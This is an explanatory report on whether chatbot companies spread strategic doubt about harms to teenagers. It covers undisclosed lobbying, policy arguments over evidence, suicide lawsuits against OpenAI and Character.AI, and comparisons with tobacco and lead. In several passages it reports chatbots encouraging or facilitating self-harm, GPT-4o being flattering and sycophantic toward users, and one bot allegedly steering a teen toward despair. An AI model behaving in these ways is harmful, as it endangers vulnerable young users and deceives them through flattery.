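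A committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety groups to back it. Gizmodo calls OpenAI the coalition's biggest funder, and the San Francisco Standard described it as the only one. According to a Standard investigation summarised by Gizmodo, the coalition's outreach messages and website did not mention OpenAI, and several groups lent their names without knowing of the connection. Futurism reports that organisers at several charities told the Standard they were "blindsided", and that at least two groups withdrew. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo.

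OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form that California requires, disclosed the sponsorship by giving the committee's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But few people check such forms before answering an email. The groups needed to know who was paying because the coalition was asking them to lend their reputations, and particularly because the sponsor had an interest in the wording of the measure. In March 2026 EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined other groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue.

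This is a real but partial instance of hidden sponsorship. It is weak evidence of strategic doubt, because the coalition was campaigning for restrictions on chatbots, whereas the tobacco industry's hidden consultants disputed the harm. FOSI's *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member* announces OpenAI's membership of the child-safety charity and quotes the company, which shows how easily OpenAI can support a group openly.

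### What the industry has told legislators

Cigarette makers told legislators for decades that nobody had proved the harm, but the chatbot industry's trade groups rarely make that argument. NetChoice (2026) opposed a Pennsylvania bill, writing that it would do little about "the real harms motivating the legislation". *Illinois SB 316, the Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act* (Bos, 2026), NetChoice's testimony against an Illinois bill, supports protecting young users from harm but objects to the liability that companies would face.

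Most of the objections concern scope and cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued against SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, because it might cover tools for tutoring or mock interviews (CCIA, 2025). Daily Journal reported that TechNet, which represents technology executives, also called the bill's definition of a companion chatbot too broad. Trade groups used similar arguments against the bill that Newsom vetoed, according to Tech Policy Press. A legislator can weigh these objections without knowing whether chatbots cause suicide.

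Some of the industry's arguments do depend on evidence. SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and within days TechNet (2026) asked senators to see how the law worked before tightening it through a new bill, SB 300. SB 300 would have replaced the duty to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material with a duty to prevent it. TechNet said there was no evidence the existing law was insufficient, and offered to discuss changes "informed by actual experience".

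Legislators can get evidence from experience with a law, so TechNet was not demanding impossible proof. But it did not say how long they should wait or what result would show that the law had failed. The law was also likely to produce less evidence than its author had planned. The version described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243* required regular outside audits and published summaries of the findings, and both TechNet and CCIA opposed the bill. Amendments then removed the audits, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). It is not clear who asked for the removal. Companies must still report how often they refer users to crisis services, but only from July 2027. The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to 0 without waiting, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

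CCIA came closer to an impossible demand in August 2026, in a letter to a US Senate committee about three bills on children's online safety. CCIA (2026) asked that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, be required to "show actual harm to a consumer" whenever it enforced them. The FTC would then have to establish specific causation, which is harder than showing that a product is dangerous, and could do little until a child had been hurt. CCIA also opposed compulsory outside audits in one of the bills, saying they could expose users' private information and companies' trade secrets. Together, these requests would raise the burden of proof and remove a source of evidence that could meet it.

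CCIA also makes a serious argument in the letter that a vague duty of care would penalise companies that invest in safety, because they must first find out their users' ages and would then become liable for what they know, while a company that never checked would escape liability. Clear statutory duties, which CCIA prefers, could avoid this problem if they applied to companies that do not check.

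CCIA also wants one of the bills to cover only chatbots designed and marketed to simulate a lasting relationship. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, rejects this distinction. It cites a British survey in which teenagers' favourite "companion" was ChatGPT, so a law limited to products marketed as companions would miss most of the use. However, CCIA's narrower law would still cover the products that did worse in a test described in the same report, in which companion products responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies only 22.2% of the time, compared with more than 80% for general-purpose chatbots.

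The companies do not always side with their trade groups. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, another bill on companion chatbots and children. The bill required operators to verify users' ages and carry out a safety audit, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). OpenAI already had a system for predicting age, so the law might burden its rivals more than OpenAI. But an audit could embarrass OpenAI too, so its support is better evidence of good faith than a general promise.

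### Evidence as a reason to wait or to act

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can keep that evidence from being produced. Companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and much of the research comes from the firms that rules would affect, so a legislature that waits for better evidence may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues wrote about AI in general, mostly with larger dangers in mind than chatbots' effects on children.

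Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on selling a chatbot to minors. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them report incidents or admit outside assessors. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, since these produce the missing evidence and cost much less.

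A ban can require stronger evidence than a reporting rule, because how likely harm must be to justify acting depends on the damage a false alarm and a missed harm would each do. If wrongly banning chatbots for minors would do as much damage as wrongly allowing them, the threshold for a ban is a 50% chance of harm. If needlessly imposing a reporting rule would do a twentieth as much damage as wrongly going without one, the threshold falls to about 5%. These figures are invented, but someone who thinks the evidence is too weak for a ban could still consistently support compulsory reporting.

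Casper and colleagues also print three calls for caution and ask readers to guess which came from the debate over AI. One is from a cancer doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress opposing an AI bill in 2024, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The three sound alike, but this does not show that the members of Congress had the same motives as the people behind the other two, and the wording gives readers little evidence of whether a speaker is honest.

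*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* calls for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules. Casper and colleagues found that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not identify them. Readers had a right to know about these affiliations, but this is hidden sponsorship only in a loose sense, since the authors said they were giving their personal views and nobody has shown that a company commissioned the article.

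The case for waiting is strongest for bans. A ban would take chatbots away from the teenagers they help as well as those they harm, and nobody knows which group is larger. In McBain and colleagues' survey, most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, so some of them might lose the only place where they talk about their troubles. Products also change quickly, and a ban may remain in force after the failures that prompted it have been fixed. More evidence is also coming. According to JCOTS, sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and researchers could compare them with states that had not.

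This argument bears on the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would bar companion chatbots for everyone under 18. SmarterArticles reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. The argument is somewhat weaker, however, because Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, had already ended open-ended chats for minors in late 2025 and evidently did not think it needed conclusive proof first.

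Waiting is also reasonable only while somebody is collecting the evidence. The committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 said the investigation must continue, but it lapsed. People can consider the science unsettled and still support action. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for a technology think tank, warns against "moral panic" and opposes a ban for minors, but also recommends funding more research and says that recent events, including child suicides, establish a clear need for effective rules. JCOTS, which has no product to defend, found little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It still recommended legislation, partly to force companies to disclose more.

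Casper and colleagues are too quick to assume that process rules impose almost no burden. They describe the burden of a badly drafted rule on registering AI systems as some unnecessary paperwork. Requiring companies to count children's suicidal conversations is much more intrusive, because companies must work out which users are children and analyse what those children write.

### Who can study real conversations

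Only the companies can see what large numbers of teenagers say to chatbots and how the replies change over time, but outsiders can ask people to donate their records. JCOTS describes a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 users who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. These records are direct evidence of what the chatbots did, but they can't be used to estimate how common the harm is because they came only from people who reported being harmed.

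The US government has the power to look further. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to hand over information about their chatbots. FTC (2025) lists the subjects:

- how the companies make money from users' engagement
- how they develop and approve characters
- how they test for harm, before and after release, and reduce it, particularly for children
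- how they enforce age limits
- what they do with personal information from conversations

SmarterArticles adds that the orders covered statistics on sensitive conversations with minors. If so, the FTC may hold the best figures in existence.

The public has apparently seen none of them in the fifteen months since. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, and such studies are slow. Its study of social media and video services began with orders in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. In September 2026 the agency was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers of AI, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, but it is unclear whether that investigation is related to the 2025 orders. The companies are not to blame for the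 FTC's pace, but the orders do not stop them from publishing their own figures.

Their main reason for not sharing conversations is privacy, and it is a good one. Teenagers tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and deleting a name does not disguise someone who has described their school, family and illness. Character.AI's bankruptcy has shown how exposed these records are. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that one bidder offered $10 million for a package that included users' chat histories. Character.AI said in December 2026 that the winning bidder would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

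Privacy limits how companies can share data, but they can still publish counts. OpenAI could use its age-prediction system to publish a separate monthly figure for minors from its estimate of users who show signs of suicidal planning, without revealing anyone's messages.

The launch of ChatGPT for Teens made such figures more useful. Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the new version restricts content about suicide and self-harm, and that campaigners are calling for openness about it. OpenAI began releasing it on 18 August 2026 and planned to reach its last market, Australia, three weeks later. Comparing countries during those weeks could show whether dangerous replies became rarer, though three weeks would be too short to detect any change in teenagers' health.

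Research on health needs a record of how much each teenager used a chatbot before their troubles began. Medical records do not contain this, so researchers need the companies' help, which they did not need for Bendectin. If teenagers and their parents agreed, the companies could supply dates and hours of use without any of the conversations, so privacy is hardly an objection. OpenAI's announcement of its grants for research on teenagers offers money but does not mention such records, and applicants must show that they have access to the people they want to study.

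## The chatbot lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

A family that believes a chatbot contributed to a child's death can sue without waiting for the FTC or for a study of thousands of teenagers, and a court can order the company to hand over records that nobody else can see. By December 2026, dozens of families and users had sued chatbot companies and nine states had sued OpenAI, but no court had decided whether a chatbot caused anyone's death. Most of what the public knows about these cases therefore consists of disputed allegations.

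### From one family to nine states

Megan Garcia filed the first of the best-known suits in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that chatbots on the companion service Character.AI had abused him emotionally and sexually and that he had come to use them obsessively. She sued the service's owner, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology.

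The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, mainly because they said a chatbot's output is speech. Futurism reports their argument that the US Constitution protects even speech that allegedly leads to suicide. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including claims against Google. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) slightly overstates this as a rejection of the free-speech argument. Conway said the companies had not explained why a language model's words count as speech, and left them free to raise the argument again later. She made no finding about how Sewell died, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

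Garcia and families in several other states settled with the companies in January 2026. The parties did not publish the terms, and no higher court reviewed Conway's ruling.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Adam had talked to ChatGPT for months. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of defective design, negligence and failure to warn. Seven more suits followed in November on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of those seven people had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025).

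San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) put twelve ChatGPT product liability cases under a single judge in February. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) also counted a thirteenth, which had not gone through the notice procedure. The cases remain separate, but one judge handles the evidence and legal arguments they share. Only some of them concern minors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a law blog post, notes that five of the eight cases in the original request were about deaths, and that the dead were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

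On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that the state's 83-page complaint links ChatGPT to mass shootings and suicides and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. The state makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for claims a party believes but cannot yet vouch for.

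Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states have the same lawyers and that their complaints share long passages. Eight attorneys general thought the case worth bringing, but their complaints are closer to one account of the evidence than to eight. The main charge is that OpenAI had no good grounds for telling parents and others that its products were safe. As in the states' case against Meta, the eight states might win on deception without proving that a chatbot made any child ill.

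The coordinated cases were still in their early stages on 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who were waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible at all.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI replied to the Raines' suit in November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), it called Adam's death a tragedy that was "not caused by ChatGPT" and said he had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times, and that he had told it that people around him had ignored him when he reached out to them.

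OpenAI added that his own "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer. The company's terms forbid users from discussing self-harm in certain ways or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else.

The Raines read the same conversations differently. By their count, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Adam mentioned suicide a little over 200 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. They say the chatbot became his confidant, and that OpenAI's software flagged dangerous messages as he wrote them but never ended the conversations. They also point out that OpenAI does cut off requests for copyrighted material.

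Both counts may be accurate. A reply that gives a helpline number will usually mention suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions were probably attempts to help. But if each of 100 referrals used the word three times, they would account for less than a quarter of the total. Neither figure shows what the rest of the conversation was like. A chatbot could recommend a helpline a hundred times and still, in other replies, encourage the Raines' son and give him harmful information, as they allege.

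Reading the whole transcript would settle much of this. OpenAI accused the Raines of quoting "selective portions" and filed the chats under seal, citing privacy. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) acknowledges that the family wanted only part of the transcript kept secret, so they were apparently willing to have the context made public. OpenAI had a decent reason for sealing the chats at first, since a company that published a dead boy's messages without his parents' consent would deserve criticism. It also said it would follow the court's decision.

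OpenAI's misuse argument comes closer to shifting blame than its other arguments do. Manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a company that writes a rule about self-harm has foreseen that some users will bring it up. OpenAI later estimated that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their chats. Whether a 16-year-old broke the terms of use also does not affect whether the replies made him more likely to die. However, defence lawyers tend to list every possible defence because a defendant may lose the right to use any it leaves out of its answer to the complaint.

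OpenAI did not attribute everything to the user. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind of use the Raines were complaining about.

### Why a history of suicidal thoughts matters

Companies have often blamed harm on problems the victims already had. A Standard Oil supervisor did this when workers died at the tetraethyl lead plant, and Richard Sackler did it when people became addicted to OxyContin. But earlier suicidal thoughts are among the strongest known predictors of suicide, and a court deciding why one boy died could not sensibly ignore them.

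How much they help OpenAI depends on how a chatbot's effect combines with an existing risk. The table compares two imaginary teenagers, using invented figures. The percentages are the chance that a death among such teenagers would not have happened without the chatbot.

| | Yearly risk of suicide without a chatbot | If the chatbot doubles the risk | If the chatbot adds 5 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
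| No earlier suicidal thoughts | 5 in 100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Earlier suicidal thoughts | 100 in 100,000 | 50% | 5% |

If chatbots add the same small risk for everybody, OpenAI's argument is strong, because nearly all of the vulnerable teenager's risk was there already. If chatbots multiply whatever risk a person has, earlier suicidal thoughts make no difference to the percentage increase, and many more vulnerable teenagers die. Nagata and colleagues suspect that heavy use worsens existing problems, which is closer to multiplication, but nobody has measured the effect.

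Suicidal thoughts are also far more common than suicide. One in five teenagers seriously considers suicide in a given year, and even if every teenager who died by suicide came from that group, only about one in 2,900 of the group would have died. So a history of suicidal thoughts cannot by itself explain why Adam Raine died that spring when most teenagers with such a history survived. His use of ChatGPT cannot by itself explain it either, since millions of teenagers use it and come to no harm.

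Under California's "substantial factor" test, which the Los Angeles jury applied to Meta and YouTube, a defendant's conduct need not be the only cause of the harm, and a victim's unusual fragility is not a defense. But conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A jury in the Raines' case would have to ask whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved as his parents say it should have. Epidemiology cannot answer that for one person. The transcript may help, because it records what he said before and after each reply.

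One of the October 2026 suits will test what happens when this defence is missing. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical talk that convinced him life was suffering. It also says the police found no family or emotional cause. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

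If this is right, OpenAI has one fewer explanation to offer. But the absence of a known problem does not show that the chatbot was the cause. The CDC found that about half of the people who died by suicide in 2015 in the 27 states it studied had no known mental health condition. Teenagers also hide a good deal from their parents, and the account comes from a press release by the family's lawyers.

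The plaintiffs' side has its own interests, as it did in the Bendectin and MMR cases. Law firms stand to earn large fees, and the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, was an expert consultant to the plaintiffs' lawyers when the first suit against OpenAI began. The group discloses this role in its *Litigation Case Study*, so readers can take it into account, unlike Wakefield's readers in 1998.

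### Internal documents, and what they prove

Private knowledge combined with public denial would be the strongest marker of strategic doubt. No public document shows OpenAI or Character.AI accepting that its chatbot harms children, but there is weaker evidence.

Meta's internal documents are the most embarrassing. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from more than 200 pages of internal rules on what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules, which legal and policy staff had approved, allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in its own case against Meta. In the messages, safety staff warned that minors could reach romantic chatbots. Meta replied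 that the state had picked documents selectively, and that Mark Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

These papers are good evidence that Meta tolerated conduct most parents would find appalling, and that some employees objected in time. They contain no finding that the conversations injured anyone. They resemble Dow Corning's memos about leaking implants more than the tobacco companies' papers on cancer.

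The allegations against OpenAI are mostly about haste. The Raines' lawyers promised to prove that the company rushed its chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reports the same charge in the November suits, which concern GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. The plaintiffs in those suits also say that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too quick to flatter and agree with users.

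Some of this has support from outside the lawsuits. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* quoted unnamed employees who said that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Those tests were for catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons, so even if OpenAI rushed them, that is little evidence of whether it knew of a danger to lonely teenagers. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports the company's statement that GPT-4o went through thorough mental health testing before release. The results of that testing would matter a great deal, but they are not public.

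OpenAI's own account of an update in April 2025 is better evidence about sycophancy. Some of its testers felt the new version behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI released it because the figures from trial users looked good. It withdrew the update within days and called the update's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous", as Lawdragon (2026) notes in an article on the site of the Raines' law firm. The company had put a measure of what users liked ahead of a warning from its own staff, but it admitted this publicly within about a week, whereas cigarette makers took decades. The update came out after Adam Raine's death and so cannot have contributed to it, but the Raines say GPT-4o had the same fault from the start.

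Bernard and Hendrix summarise the states' complaints as arguing, from the accounts of whistleblowers and other insiders, that OpenAI should be aware of the dangers. That is a weaker claim than saying OpenAI was aware, but it still bears on strategic doubt, which covers what a company could readily find out as well as what it knows. If OpenAI skipped a test that would have shown ChatGPT making suicidal teenagers worse, and then told parents it was safe, that would resemble Midgley's assurance about lead in the streets. The evidence needed to establish whether OpenAI did this is not yet available.

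Another group of suits is about whether a company knew that a particular user was dangerous, which is a different question from whether it knew that its product makes users dangerous. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families of victims sued OpenAI for failing to alert the police about the alleged shooter. Thirty more complaints followed in September, accusing executives of protecting the company's image (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These cases may decide when a company must act on what it reads.

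### Hard litigation and the line into harassment

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, and for photographs, videos and eulogies from it. The family's lawyers called the request intentional harassment. According to Paul Roetzer, founder of the Marketing AI Institute, OpenAI's leaders reportedly said they had not known what their lawyers were doing, but he doubted this.

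A defendant in a case like this may look into the dead person's state of mind, and friends are obvious witnesses. In social media cases, the two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*), so intrusive questions are normal. Asking for the names of close friends and teachers would have been normal too. OpenAI's request for a list of mourners and copies of eulogies would find few witnesses that those names would miss, and would hurt the parents far more. OpenAI says it seeks only relevant information, and repeated this in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), but that is hard to believe of this request. Still, it is one request, and nothing public resembles Jordan's letter at R.J. Reynolds, which credited the industry's victories to the costs it imposed on plaintiffs.

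OpenAI has also subpoenaed its critics. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. OpenAI issued them in its legal fight with Elon Musk over its change from a nonprofit, and said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. One recipient, Encode, had filed a brief on Musk's side, so it was fair to ask who paid for it. But Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had also demanded messages about a California AI safety law that Encode supported and that was unrelated to Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, a manager at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

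Subpoenas are expensive and frightening for small groups, and these subpoenas were broad enough to make intimidation a reasonable suspicion. But they are poor evidence that this dispute shows the marker of attacks on researchers, because the groups were campaigning about corporate structure and AI law. No chatbot company is known to have targeted a scientist for findings about minors.

Character.AI relied on its terms of service. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had tried to move her case into arbitration, a private process without a jury, because her son had accepted the terms at 15. She said it had also argued that the terms limited its liability to $100, which Character.AI denied. Arbitration clauses are standard in online services and were there before anyone sued, so they are not a sign of a plan to hide harm to children. But they have the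 same effect, because arbitration leaves little for other families or researchers to read. Minors can often cancel contracts, so the clause is harder to enforce against a child than against an adult.

Private settlements are also common, and grieving families often want them, but they can keep evidence from other people. When Garcia's case settled, the public lost its best chance so far to see how Character.AI tested its product on minors. A sealed file in Maria Stern's case similarly kept Dow Corning's memos from surgeons for years.

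The delays in San Francisco are not good evidence of attrition. Lawyers for seven of the families asked for coordination and OpenAI supported them, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. The coordination order paused every case until a new judge took over, which also resolved OpenAI's separate request for a pause. In a related case over a killing and a suicide, OpenAI asked a federal judge to hold off on the federal claims because a similar suit was pending in state court, a request defendants routinely make. The judge refused (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

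### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, as it did with Purdue. Purdue's owners sought protection for themselves while keeping billions, but Character.AI looks more like a company that had run out of money. Investors once valued it at over $1 billion. In December it announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

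A dispute followed over the users' conversations, which were among the company's few valuable assets. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to their sale. The company says adults' data will pass to the buyer with the service, but minors' data will not.

Leaving out minors' records keeps their secrets from a buyer. But those records could show what a companion chatbot said to children over months, and researchers have no other large source. A company must preserve evidence for suits already under way, but the records of children whose families have not sued have less protection and could be deleted before researchers study them. A court could order an independent custodian to hold them under strict conditions, which would protect the children's privacy and preserve the evidence.

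### The questions still open

No court has decided whether chatbots can cause suicide or mental illness in young people (general causation), or whether one did so in any particular death (specific causation). Courts also haven't decided whether a user's own act breaks the chain of causation between the chatbot and the harm. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. In 1988 California's highest court ruled that church counsellors had no legal duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had advised. OpenAI can argue that it has even less of a duty to its users than a pastor has to the people he counsels. The families can answer that a chatbot is a designed product, and that a manufacturer's duties for a defective product don't depend on a counselling relationship.

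Two other defences, free speech and Section 230, could end cases before a court considers causation. Conway left the free speech defence open. OpenAI has raised Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, against the Raines. Stan says courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots, but Garcia's case did not test it because the defendants relied mainly on free speech. The defence looks weak because a chatbot writes its own replies.

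If a case survives these arguments, the judge will have to decide which experts the jury may hear. The families' experts will have no study that follows young users over time, and they will face some of the objections that defeated the Bendectin experts. But they will have a record of the chatbot's conversations with the person who died, which the Bendectin experts had no equivalent of. Courts can get such records quickly. In April 2026 a judge in another case gave OpenAI days to hand a man's chat logs to the lawyers of a woman who said he was stalking her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

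A trial could also reveal the results and dates of GPT-4o's mental health tests, and the warnings staff gave before its release. Lawyers could question witnesses under oath about what happened to the messages that OpenAI's software flagged, and whether anyone read them. If the company had compared versions of ChatGPT and found that one left distressed teenagers worse off, those figures would be the closest equivalent yet to the tobacco papers. If a proper comparison had found no difference, it would be the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, and the company would have good reason to show it to the jury.

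## Where the comparison with tobacco, lead and opioids fails

Lawyers suing AI companies have borrowed the strategy that worked against cigarette makers, Aaron Mak reports in Politico. Kentucky's attorney general also compared the states' case against Meta with the tobacco and opioid settlements before the states settled, according to Ingram. A strategy can work in court even if the products have little in common. Chatbots differ from cigarettes, leaded petrol and opioids in ways that make some of the companies' doubt more credible, some less credible, and some only harder to judge.

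### Less evidence and a smaller harm

When the Tobacco Institute said in 1961 that new findings weakened the case against smoking, large studies had already found lung cancer to be about ten times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. No known study has followed young chatbot users to see whether their risk of suicide changed. A company that says nobody has shown chatbots to raise this risk is therefore right, and its doubt is more credible than the cigarette makers' was. It has no such grounds for doubting that chatbots give teenagers dangerous replies, because several teams have recorded them.

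The possible harm is also smaller. *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point*, by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, says tobacco kills nearly two-thirds of long-term users. About 1,500 American teenagers die by suicide each year, and about 6.4 million use a chatbot daily. Even if chatbots caused every one of those deaths, which nobody claims, they would kill about one daily user in 4,300 each year. A far smaller share would still mean many dead children, but researchers would struggle to detect it and could honestly remain uncertain for years.

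The early years of leaded petrol are a closer match. In 1923 nobody had studied the exhaust either, and the uncertainty lasted for decades because the manufacturers paid for most of the research. Naomi Oreskes, a historian who co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, a book on campaigns against inconvenient science, compares AI with the chemical industry in the podcast interview *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (Your Undivided Attention, 2025). She says that chemicals brought great benefits, but that DuPont knew long ago that some were potentially harmful and spreading everywhere, and that exposure is now so widespread that it is almost impossible to tell what any one chemical does. Chatbots could reach that point quickly, because nearly two-thirds of American teenagers already use them and those who don't may soon be too unusual to make a fair comparison group. The lack of evidence is a good reason for doubt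 in 2026, but it would be a weaker one in 2036 for a company that had done little to collect more.

### A product that changes within months

A smoker who kept to one brand inhaled much the same smoke for years. But OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since Adam Raine used it in early 2025, so a study that follows teenagers for three years will mostly describe products that are no longer available. Capelouto (2026) makes a similar complaint about the social media trials in *Tech faces its Big Tobacco moment, but teens have already moved on*.

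A company can honestly answer almost any study by saying that it has since changed the model. Because it can give the same answer to each new study, the effect can be the same as demanding impossible proof, even if nobody intends that. Critics can reasonably ask a company that says it has fixed a fault to show measurements of the fault in both versions.

Chatbots also answer each user differently, so hours of use are a poor measure of exposure. Suppose 2% of daily users have dangerous conversations, and these triple their risk of attempting suicide. This would raise the average risk among daily users by only 4%. To detect that increase from hours of use alone, researchers would have to compare nearly 50,000 teenagers who had attempted suicide with as many who had not. They would need far fewer if they knew which teenagers had had dangerous conversations. Until they do, a study of hours of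 use that finds no added risk is weak evidence that the most vulnerable users are safe.

A chatbot company can correct a fault in its product and go on selling it, whereas a cigarette maker who accepted that smoking caused cancer had no safe cigarette to sell. The chatbot company has less to gain from denying a fault, so its doubts are more likely to be honest, unless the fault also attracts customers. That may be true of companion chatbots, which people use because they become attached to them. Their makers' doubts about emotional dependence therefore deserve more suspicion than doubts about, for example, a badly worded crisis message.

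### Harm through conversation

Lead damages a child's brain whatever the child is thinking, but a chatbot's reply depends on what the user typed, and its effect depends on the user's state of mind. A remark about the pointlessness of life might help one teenager with a philosophy essay and push another towards despair. Distressed teenagers also have different conversations from other teenagers, so their distress partly determines what they are exposed to. This makes reverse causation harder to rule out than it was for cigarettes, and honest doubt harder to tell from strategic doubt.

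A user's contribution to the harm does not absolve the company. Opioids, like chatbots, are more dangerous to some people than to others, and Richard Sackler used this to blame "the abusers". *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm because, although they cannot control every reply, they can monitor use and keep some control after release. A cigarette maker could not see a customer falling ill or change a cigarette after selling it. A chatbot company's defence that a user was already in distress is weaker if the distress was visible in the conversation.

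Sackler left out the drug, but the opposite simplification, leaving out the user's history, is also common. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* criticises a television programme for reducing the subject to chatbots that drive vulnerable people to harm while their makers barely try to stop it.

### An exact record of each exchange

Smokers' lawyers had to rely on people's memories to reconstruct decades of smoking, whereas a chatbot log preserves every word. But no one can tell from the log what the user would have done without the chatbot.

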